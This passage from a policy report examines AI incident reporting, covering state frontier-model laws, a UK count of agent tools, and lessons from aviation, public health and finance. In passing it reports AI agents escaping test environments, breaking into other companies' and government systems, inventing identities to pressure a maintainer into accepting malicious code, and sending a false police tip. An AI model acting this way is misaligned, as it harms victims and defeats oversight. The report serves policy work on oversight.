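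The state laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that New York's act does not count companies as frontier developers if they only use, deploy, license, host or build on other companies' models.

The models that people run themselves are also usually too small to count as frontier models. In the SentinelLABS scans, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A plausible model with 14 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would therefore take 6 × 14 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 1.3 × 10^24, which is about one-eightieth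 of the threshold. Under the three state laws, a critical safety incident has to involve a frontier model, so nobody would have to report it if an agent built on this model killed a hundred people.

Larger open-weight models may cross the threshold, which would give their makers the same duties as OpenAI. But SentinelLABS notes that others can retrain the weights and build them into systems "the releasing lab will never observe", so the reporting deadline may never start. Governor Kathy Hochul anticipated part of this problem when she signed the New York act. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), her memo would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports on a model that an unaffiliated party has modified. This is fair to the developer but gives the state no more information about what happened.

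The Institute for Law & AI defends mandatory reporting by arguing that AI companies know much more about the technology and its risks than governments do. But when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer and it misbehaves, the developer knows no more about the incident than the government does. This isn't true of agents built on hosted models such as Claude, because every request passes through the developer's servers.

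Lawmakers had good reason to exempt small operators. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that the revenue and compute thresholds keep the act from covering smaller developers and business users. A bakery that uses an agent to answer emails cannot be expected to write a catastrophic risk assessment. But the same thresholds also exempt it from reporting incidents, which would take far less work.

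### The UK study of 177,000 agent tools

The UK government's AI Security Institute did not need a reporting rule to notice the growth of agents that act on the world. Its study *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Developers package these tools in small programs called MCP servers. A search of the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery produced 73,338 candidate servers. Removing duplicates, entries that no user had starred, and entries that a language model judged not to be real servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

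The language model also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Fourteen people with machine learning degrees each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and their answers matched the model's 81 per cent of the time.

Action tools made up only 36 per cent of the published tools, but their share of downloads more than doubled:

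| Measure | Earlier figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Published tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Monthly downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
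| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

*How are AI Agents used?*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, gives the starting share of action tools as 24 per cent, which hardly changes the trend. A general-purpose tool gives an agent an open environment such as a web browser or a whole computer. Nearly all downloads of such tools were of ones that let agents act, so agents are gaining the most freedom where it is hardest to limit what they do.

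Public tools can reveal a change early. Stein found an unofficial tool for Google Calendar on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. The institute worked with the Bank of England, which wanted to know whether agents had begun to make payments. Stein collected the last download figures on 1 March 2026 and the study came out that month, so British officials had numbers only weeks old.

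The download figures are much less reliable than the count of tools. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data, which record installations rather than use. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day may add thirty downloads a month, while a company that runs one stored copy for a year adds none. The data also omit servers that agents reach over the internet without installing anything.

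Another problem is that Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has 20 action tools and 5 perception tools, which only read data, an agent that installs it and only ever reads data would still add 20 uses of action tools to the total and only 5 of perception tools. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers also accounted for 79 per cent of downloads, so misclassifying a single popular server could noticeably change the result. The rise from 27 to 65 per cent is large enough that the direction is probably right, but it measures what developers install, not how often agents act.

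The figures also do not show which model used a tool. Some of these agents run on Claude or GPT, whose developers can monitor them, and others run on models that people host on their own computers. The study therefore cannot show how many agents have no developer to report on them. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents begin to write their own tools as they need them, because those tools would never appear on a public site.

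A later count is higher. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, August 2026) reports that the security company Island examined 475,865 tools in 33,563 server builds. Island was looking for security weaknesses and chose its sample differently, so the difference between the two totals is not a growth rate.

### What Matias and Zhang ask of New York

In October, Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) cited the British findings to argue that New York needs reports on much more than frontier models. They presented the findings as figures on downloaded agents, although Stein had counted tools. They were also responding to University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June that locally run models could drive self-spreading malware.

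Their memo, published by the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, makes these requests:

- judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it, instead of by training compute;
- collect reports from the whole "deployment supply chain", because the makers of open-weight models cannot observe incidents;
- develop standards for incident reports and for the analysis that follows an incident;
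- make reporting cheaper, and set strong rules on documenting and limiting conflicts of interest.

In their summary of the memo, Matias and Zhang do not specify who would have to file reports. The supply chain could include the site that offers a model for download, the cloud company that rents out the computer and the shop that runs the agent. The reports would presumably go to what Matias and Zhang call DIGIT, the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

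Training compute is a poor guide to what an agent can do, since the same model is far more dangerous with a bank account than without one. But a developer knows how much compute it has used, and that number stays the same after release. A user can change an agent's autonomy and tools by editing a settings file. If a law used these to decide who is covered, a student could come under it by adding a browser tool. Autonomy and tools would work better as criteria for which *events* to report, which is roughly how the federal definition of a control incident uses an agent's uninstructed actions.

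New York would probably need a new statute for the widest of these requests. Rules that implement an act can hardly impose duties on companies the act leaves out, although DWT describes the office's rulemaking power as broad. The office can recommend changes to the legislature in its annual reports, the first due in January 2028.

Simpler reporting could come sooner, because the act already requires a channel for members of the public. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what a report must contain, including why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. If an unknown agent wrecks a shop owner's website, the owner can't know whether a frontier model was behind it. The office could accept "unknown" as an answer and keep the report.

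### Who else could see an agent misbehave

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* makes the general case for looking beyond the developer, because general-purpose AI systems can cause many kinds of harm in many settings and some of their abilities may be discovered only after release. The people who might notice these harms and abilities have very different pieces of the evidence.

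A model-hosting site can see who uploaded a model and how often it is downloaded, but it cannot track the copies after that. Download totals would still be useful because most people choose from a few models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were consistently the three most common families in the SentinelLABS scans. A cyber agency would want to know if downloads of a model unusually good at hacking suddenly rose. The site has a commercial reason not to report this, since it depends on the people who upload models and would not want to call their work dangerous. Publishing totals takes little effort and exposes nobody. A list of who downloaded what would reveal companies' plans and what journalists and safety researchers are investigating, and would still miss anyone who got a copy elsewhere.

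Cloud providers know more, because they have their customers' details and receive complaints about attacks from their machines. They can also switch a machine off. Large cloud companies hosted about 56,000 of the exposed machines that SentinelLABS found, or 32 per cent. But a provider that had to look for misbehaving agents would need to inspect its customers' work, which may include medical records or trade secrets. Customers would object, and many would move to a provider in another country. A narrower duty would require a provider to report only when it has already shut down an agent for attacking someone else's system. The provider would already have the evidence, so it would not need to inspect any more of its customers' work, though it might be reluctant to disclose that an attack came from its machines.

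This duty would not cover an agent running in someone's home, because an internet provider does not control its customers' computers. Home and telecom networks accounted for another 32 per cent of the exposed machines. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network behind nearly a fifth of the machines, so investigators have no obvious person to contact about them.

Security firms work across many networks, so they can notice when the same odd behaviour appears at several companies. They cannot see a well-configured private machine from outside, and they often cannot tell whether a person or an agent carried out an attack. Their clients usually pay for confidentiality, so a duty to report what they find inside a client's network could make companies slower to call for help. A duty to share patterns with the names removed would do less damage. These firms also sell protection against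 the dangers they describe, so an agency should ask for the data behind any headline number they give.

Victims are often the first to see harm, as Hugging Face was. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. To the maintainer, this may have looked like a quarrel with several pushy strangers. Volunteer maintainers mostly lack the time to report incidents, whereas companies may keep quiet about a breach to protect their reputation. Fining volunteers for failing to recognise an AI agent would be unreasonable. A short voluntary form, followed by a reply explaining what the agency did, would probably bring in more reports.

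The person running the agent has the best evidence, including the instructions, the choice of tools and perhaps a full log. This person also has the most to lose, because a report could lead to a lawsuit or a police investigation. Many users would not know that anything had happened, particularly if the agent worked overnight. A general duty on individuals to report would be nearly unenforceable, and their logs may contain years of private email. It would be more reasonable to place the duty on businesses that run agents for paying customers, since they can keep logs as a condition of offering the service. These businesses would still need some protection for early reports, for the same reasons as the large developers.

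### The cost to open research

Many of these duties would burden open models more than closed ones. A company with a closed model has central logs and lawyers, while a graduate student who publishes a modified model has neither. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones in the United States and hand leadership in open models to other countries. This argument is about regulation in general, but it applies with some force to a reporting duty on whoever releases a model, because that person would be responsible for copies they cannot see.

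New York's act exempts universities, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. A similar exemption in a wider law would help some researchers, but not independent ones or small nonprofits. It might not help universities either if the duty fell on hosting sites, because a site that faced fines over a model's later use could refuse uploads from people it did not know. The site would also have difficulty citing an accepted standard in its defence, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

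Open release also makes it easier for outsiders to find and report problems. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* mentions outside security researchers who reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had left its test environment. With a closed model, outsiders usually need the developer's permission to run a comparable test with the safeguards off. If a reporting duty drove researchers away from open models, governments would lose warnings from some of the people most likely to find a problem before an attacker does.

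Governments can collect part of the evidence themselves. In July 2024 NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models, compare its findings with set thresholds, and act when the risks became significant enough. The British tool count took a similar approach on a small scale, using public data and placing no duty on the tools' publishers. It gave officials a trend in payments, but they could not have learned from it that a particular agent had emptied a particular account. They would still need a report of that from the bank, the cloud provider or the account's owner. A reporting duty limited to such events would not burden a student who publishes a model.

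## Warning systems in aviation, public health and finance

A duty to report serious events achieves little unless people file the reports and someone with authority acts on them. Aviation regulators, health ministries and financial supervisors have worked on both problems for decades.

### Aviation: reports to an agency that cannot punish

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

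The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected safety reports since April 1976. Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can report a hazard or a mistake, even their own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask NASA who filed a report or use the report in enforcement. NASA deletes the identifying details and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name to the reporter as a receipt. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

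The receipt matters because the FAA may learn of the same violation from another source. It can then still record a violation, but it will impose no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

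An AI law whose deadline runs from discovery, like California's, could borrow the words "should have known" from aviation's rules, under which a pilot can't gain time by overlooking an obvious mistake. The aviation terms are also permanent, whereas the liability relief that US officials recommended for AI companies in November would last 12 months.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2023, up from 90,100 in 2014. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter with questions. When they see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can remove it. In February 2026 the program received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports.

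Those figures give less reason to worry that a lower reporting threshold would bring in more reports than an office could handle. ASRS copes because its analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. A state emergency agency would need people who know AI agents as well as those analysts know aviation, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

NASA says the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and to the development of collision-avoidance equipment. Many of its results are smaller. After a 2023 alert, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, so the evidence for its value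 is fixes like these and fifty years of continued use.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

NASA has no authority to correct the hazards reported to it, and the FAA does not always act on the data it has. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the analysis of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents. It found that aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025, and within 500 feet 348 times.

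These counts came from the FAA's flight performance data, not from ASRS reports. The danger was also evident from the route's design, since a helicopter flying it over the river's eastern shore at the highest recommended altitude would pass about 75 feet below a jet landing on one of the runways. FAA rules required a yearly review of the route chart, but the agency could not produce a record of any review.

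Local controllers and helicopter operators had also tried to warn the FAA, but it did not act on their recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The board also heard that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*.

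The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision, though it could have done so years earlier. OpenAI's staff likewise saw their agents misbehave in June 2026 and let the test continue. Another report would not have helped much in either case unless someone had been required to respond to it.

### What makes near-miss reporting work

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, most of the evidence about them will come from near misses.

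The nine industries rarely use one system both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who fear a fine don't report their mistakes. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, which tend to cover severe harm. Near-miss systems are mostly voluntary, and Wei and Heim found agreement in the research they reviewed that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. A similar arrangement for AI would have one channel for serious incidents, with penalties for failing to report them, and another for near misses, run by an agency that cannot fine anyone.

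Definitions also have to be clear. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. An AI law that exempted events "during testing" would encourage similar under-reporting.

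It also helps if people reporting an incident don't have to work out which agency to call. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of anything from chemical spills to railway accidents and forwards each to the right agency. With a similar centre in Canberra, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach would not have sat in a public inbox for a day and a half.

Good terms do not guarantee participation. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and also had NASA run its version, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS, and it runs other voluntary programmes with the help of labour unions, which are rare in AI companies.

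### Public health: a list and four questions

The International Health Regulations require countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that may cross borders. They bind 196 countries, and the latest amendments apply to 182 of them, according to the overview in WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

A government that learns of an outbreak turns to Annex 2 of the text, WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. It must notify WHO of every case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For cholera, pneumonic plague, Ebola and several other diseases that can spread fast, it must work through four questions. It must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, including illness of unknown cause:

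1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A state must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to at least two of the questions. If it answers "yes" to fewer than two, it must reassess when it learns more. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and then 24 hours to notify WHO under Article 6, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces.

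The impact can count as serious before anyone falls ill if the risk is large enough. The 2024 amendments also strengthened the rule for unclear cases. A state that cannot yet answer the questions "should" keep WHO advised, where the earlier text had "may". WHO generally does not share the information it receives with other countries until it declares an emergency or another listed condition applies, so a state risks less by giving early notice.

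Gomez and colleagues built a similar list for AI. Their criteria call for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm, for three kinds of event: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of model weights; and loss of control by the developer. The Hugging Face breach would qualify under the third.

The four questions can also be adapted to AI, and the table applies a reworded version to the breach. This is only an illustration, since no law contains such a test. The table assumes that the staff who answered the alert on 27 June did not know that colleagues had noticed forbidden internet access in May.

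| Adapted question | 27 June, on what the responders saw | 27 June, with the May sightings added | 20 July, when OpenAI made the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the actual or potential harm outside the company serious? | No | Arguable: agents trained to attack software could reach the internet | Yes: they had run commands on another company's live systems |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes: agents were passing messages through a package server | Yes | Yes |
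| Could it spread to other organisations? | No: it seemed confined to the research network | Yes | Yes |
| Might governments or other companies restrict services because of it? | No | No | Arguable |
| Result | One "yes": reassess | At least two: notify | At least three: notify |

Given both sets of sightings, OpenAI would have had to notify a government by 30 June, before the break-in, but the alert alone would not have required it to. Because the result depends on whether the person answering has all the company's evidence, a law that adopted such a test would also have to require developers to collect their alerts in one place.

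The second question, whether an event is unusual, is less useful for AI than for disease. Epidemiologists know what an ordinary influenza season looks like, but much of what agents do is new to everyone, so the answer may nearly always be "yes". The decision would then depend on the other questions, which would still screen out some events. The false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police was certainly unusual, but a single tip that the police could discard would probably not get a second "yes".

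### How well states keep to the health rules

Most of the delay in public health comes before anyone has to notify WHO. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 outbreaks in Africa in 2024. Only 39.8 per cent met the target of less than three days between the first case falling ill and a patient reaching a health facility, while 73.5 per cent met the one-day target for the next step, reporting to authorities within the country. The figures come from unaudited government questionnaires and omit outbreaks that governments did not report, so the true performance may be worse. OpenAI likewise took longer to detect its breach of the Medicare portal than to report it.

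The next delay occurs inside the government. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* reports a survey of the national offices that notify WHO, in which 89 per cent considered 24 hours a reasonable deadline but 40.2 per cent first needed clearance from two or three people or offices. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* found that 5 per cent of respondents had at some point decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". An AI developer's engineers would probably need clearance from lawyers and executives, who have similar fears.

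A state can also disclose very little. On 2 October 2026 WHO learned from the media that an employee of a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Russia, had died after severe pneumonia. It asked the Russian authorities for information the next day. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that states have 24 hours to answer such requests, but Russia replied on 6 October and did not identify the cause. Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting* argues that the regulations cannot hold a country accountable for this. WHO is also weaker now because the United States completed its withdrawal in January 2026 and WHO cut its planned budget by a fifth.

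*A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that critics accused WHO of causing needless fear when it declared an emergency over swine flu in 2009. In 2014, WHO responded slowly to Ebola, and some later reviews concluded that a faster and better coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths. A government office that receives AI warnings should expect complaints both that it causes needless fear and that it responds too slowly, and an early false alarm may make it slower to respond to the next warning.

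### Finance: adding up small incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks, insurers and other financial firms report major computer incidents. Gomez and colleagues list its main numerical thresholds:

- more than 10 per cent of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- effects in two or more EU member states;
- a financial impact of more than €100,000.

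The financial threshold is a tiny fraction of the $1 billion threshold in California's AI law. Regulators can set it that low partly because a bank can count its affected clients and time an outage. These measures would work well for some AI incidents, such as an agent breaking into a company, where the affected machines and hours can be counted, but they would not capture the harm from a chatbot that worsens a delusion.

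DORA also requires firms to add up incidents that share a root cause. Suppose one faulty update causes three outages in a month, each affecting a different 40,000 clients. No single outage reaches the threshold of 100,000 clients, but together they exceed it, with 120,000 affected. California's AI law has no such provision.

Gomez and colleagues tried this idea on AI by assessing ten cases against eight criteria drawn partly from DORA and the health regulations. Five cases warranted escalation, two warranted a lower-level alert and three warranted neither. One of the five was the mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. It qualified only because the criteria allowed the images to be assessed together.

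The difficulty is deciding whether incidents share a cause. Two outages from one software update clearly do. If one model breaks out of two different tests, the cause could be the model's training or two unrelated mistakes in the tests. A developer that wanted to avoid a report would argue for the second explanation. DORA's record is still short, since its rules have applied only since January 2025.

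### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Under DORA, each firm reports its own incidents, but some dangers build up in areas that no single supervisor monitors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurer AIG took on enormous risks in a part of its business that regulators barely supervised. Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, the heads of the federal financial regulators sit on it, and a research office collects data for it.

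The council can recommend that a regulator tighten its rules. It can also place a company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure could threaten the financial system. That takes a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary must be in the majority.

The council has seldom used the stronger power. In 2013 and 2014 it designated AIG, Prudential, GE Capital and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. By the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. Industry critics thought the designations arbitrary and expensive, while supporters of stricter regulation complained that the council had stopped using its main power.

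The power to recommend also has limits. In 2012 the council proposed reforms to money market funds, which investors use much like bank accounts, after the responsible regulator had failed to agree on any. The regulator adopted new rules in 2014, but in March 2020 investors withdrew money so fast that the Federal Reserve had to intervene again. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested that legislators consider whether the council's authority matched its mission.

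The council is the closest precedent for AI harms that fall under no single agency, such as a fall in junior hiring. Its history suggests that officials who meet regularly can identify a shared danger but may wait years before anyone with the power to act does so.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Tens of thousands of people report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), so removing a pilot's name usually hides the pilot. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks, so someone reading an anonymous report about an agent that escaped a hacking test could narrow its source to a few developers and, within each, a handful of engineers. A confidential reporting system for AI would have to limit who reads the reports as well as remove names. But having so few companies also helps, because an official could telephone all of them in a morning.

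AI products also change much faster than aircraft. The approach to Dulles on which the TWA flight crashed would have been just as dangerous a year later, so a warning about it stayed useful. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to Fable 5 within the first half of 2026, and a careful study of one model's behaviour may appear after the company has replaced it. The main failures in the Hugging Face case involved test networks, monitoring and ignored alarms, and lessons about these should last longer.

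Health officials can list smallpox by name because laboratories agree on how to identify it. AI has few categories with that level of agreement. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus even on what an AI "incident" is. When Gomez and colleagues scored the deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots, neither reached level 4 of 5 in any category, although regulators had treated both as severe. The scales did not describe distress, dependence or lost dignity well.

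Trade secrets may be the hardest difference to overcome. A pilot who reports a confusing chart reveals nothing of commercial value to a rival airline. An AI company that explains why its agents misbehaved may have to describe its training methods, and Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share such details. An agency could keep them confidential and publish only the general lesson, as NASA does. But other developers might need the details to check whether their own models have the same fault, and if a regulator withheld them, those developers would have to trust its account.

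## What the cases share and who could be responsible

Aviation, public health and finance each have an office that expects warnings and has an agreed way to handle them. AI has no such office for most of the developments described so far, so governments learned of them in very different ways.

| Case | Who saw it first | Rule that might have applied | When a government learned | What governments did |
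|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI staff saw early signs in May; Hugging Face detected the break-in in July | California's SB 53 (state officials said no); EU AI Act (disputed) | By 16 July 2026, from the victim, which did not know whose agents they were | Hearing and investigation in California; investigation by the EU's AI Office |
| Agents on government systems, such as the Medicare portal | OpenAI, by 12 August, in a search of old records | None clearly | 10 September, 83 days after the break-in | Taskforce and review in Australia; after similar cases, a task force and voluntary reporting in the US |
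| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Developers, in users' conversations | EU AI Act in principle; SB 243's yearly reports from July 2027 | No single date; mostly from deaths that became public | New state laws; FTC questions to seven companies |
| Fall in junior hiring | Researchers with payroll data | New York's question on layoff notices, which does not cover hiring | August 2025, when the Stanford study came out | More layoff-notice laws; bills in Congress |
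| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, by late February 2026 | None that required a notice | By 7 April 2026; exact date not public | Same-day warning to banks; executive order eight weeks later |
| Agents built from free parts | A British government institute and security researchers | None | March 2026 for the overall trend; possibly never for single incidents | Monitoring of public data |

There is no evidence that a government first learned of any of the six cases through a mandatory AI reporting rule. The information came from a victim, from developers that chose to share it, or from published research and press reports.

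Officials can ignore most everyday AI failures, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, because they are familiar, no more common than last month, and visible to anyone who checks. The six cases each lacked at least one of these features. Hundreds of agents joining an attack that nobody had asked for was a new kind of failure. One firm hiring fewer graduates would have been ordinary, but the gap widened by four points in eleven months. In each of the Medicare, visa and chatbot cases, one company held almost all the evidence, so nobody else could have raised the alarm.

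By October, agents leaving their test environments were a known problem, so an official learned little from one more escape. Knowing whether there had been ten escapes that month or a thousand would have been more useful, but someone would have had to count them.

The cases also need different remedies. The break-ins fell below a legal reporting threshold, so a lower threshold would have required the developer to report them once it noticed them. Chatbot harm, junior hiring and Mythos Preview involved no single event, so a government would have needed regular measurements or notice of a new ability. Nobody was obliged to look at junior hiring or at agents built from free parts, and lowering a reporting threshold does not change that.

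### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a better set of criteria would pick out the incidents that matter. They put eight criteria in order, like a flowchart:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often are?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
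4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they should count together?
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

If an incident meets the third criterion, or is severe and crosses borders, it is escalated, which means governments should coordinate internationally. Incidents with weaker signs of a wider risk lead to an alert, and the rest are discarded. For each incident, Gomez and colleagues asked at which step the criteria would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed.

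Five incidents led to escalation: a Chinese state-linked espionage campaign that used Claude, the Grok deepfakes, psychological harm among chatbot users, a group of Russian influence campaigns, and a network of more than 280 websites that fed Russian disinformation into AI training data. Two led to alerts. In one, Moltbook, a platform for agents, had left exposed a database holding about 1.5 million access tokens, and researchers got into it in under three minutes. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and nobody could identify the agent's operator or model. The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's role was unconfirmed, Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

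Gomez and colleagues identified four reasons from the exercise why current rules miss incidents. The rules mostly apply only after harm is confirmed, they cover incidents one at a time, they treat continuing harms as events, and they contain tests that a developer can't apply in practice. To decide whether a model has infringed fundamental rights under the EU AI Act, for example, a company would have to list every relevant obligation, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. California's numerical thresholds are much easier to apply but exclude incidents of intermediate severity, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

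These reasons explain why the rules missed the break-ins and the chatbot harm, but they explain the other cases less well. Mythos Preview was a new ability that had not yet caused an incident, and none of the eight criteria covers abilities. Junior hiring would probably not get past the first criterion, because economists still disagree about whether AI is the cause. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and rejected novelty as insufficient by itself, although it is one of the four questions in the international health rules.

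The test has serious limits. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently and that ten incidents cannot represent every risk. They also picked incidents from areas already known to be dangerous and included no sample of routine failures, so the test does not measure how many false alarms the criteria would raise. Two of the escalated cases, the Russian campaigns and the disinformation websites, share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully independent.

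Some of the results are also hard to derive from the criteria. A case needs to reach level 4 to escalate on severity. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached that level in any category, and the method has no rule for combining categories. Both cases seem to have qualified for escalation because the assessors judged the combined harm to be severe. The espionage campaign "triggered immediate escalation", but Anthropic detected and disrupted it, which does not look like a developer losing control. The test is good evidence that present definitions have gaps, since anyone can check the gaps against the statutes, but it is weak evidence that these eight criteria would work in a government office.

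### Developers under wider duties

Developers saw the early signs in four of the six cases, so the most direct answer is to make them report more. GovAI made seven recommendations to lawmakers on 18 September 2026:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
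4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours that reward early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of these address something that went wrong in the Hugging Face case, where, for example, the victim could not tell whose agents had attacked it. The EU received a notice, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

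The main objection is that the duty to report would fall on the party with the least reason to do so. Gomez and colleagues call the problem *detection asymmetry*, meaning that a developer can see the dangerous event but often not the harm that follows outside its systems, while those who could judge the harm cannot see the event. They treat this as an argument for mandatory reporting, and it is a good argument. But a company must still recognise what it has seen, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff did not.

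GovAI's list is also about incidents, so it would not have required a notice about Mythos Preview. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private agreement that comes closer to covering such a case. Under it, developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". It is unclear how much they use the agreement, and the warnings would go to competitors, not to bank supervisors.

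### Two bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bills that would create federal reporting duties.

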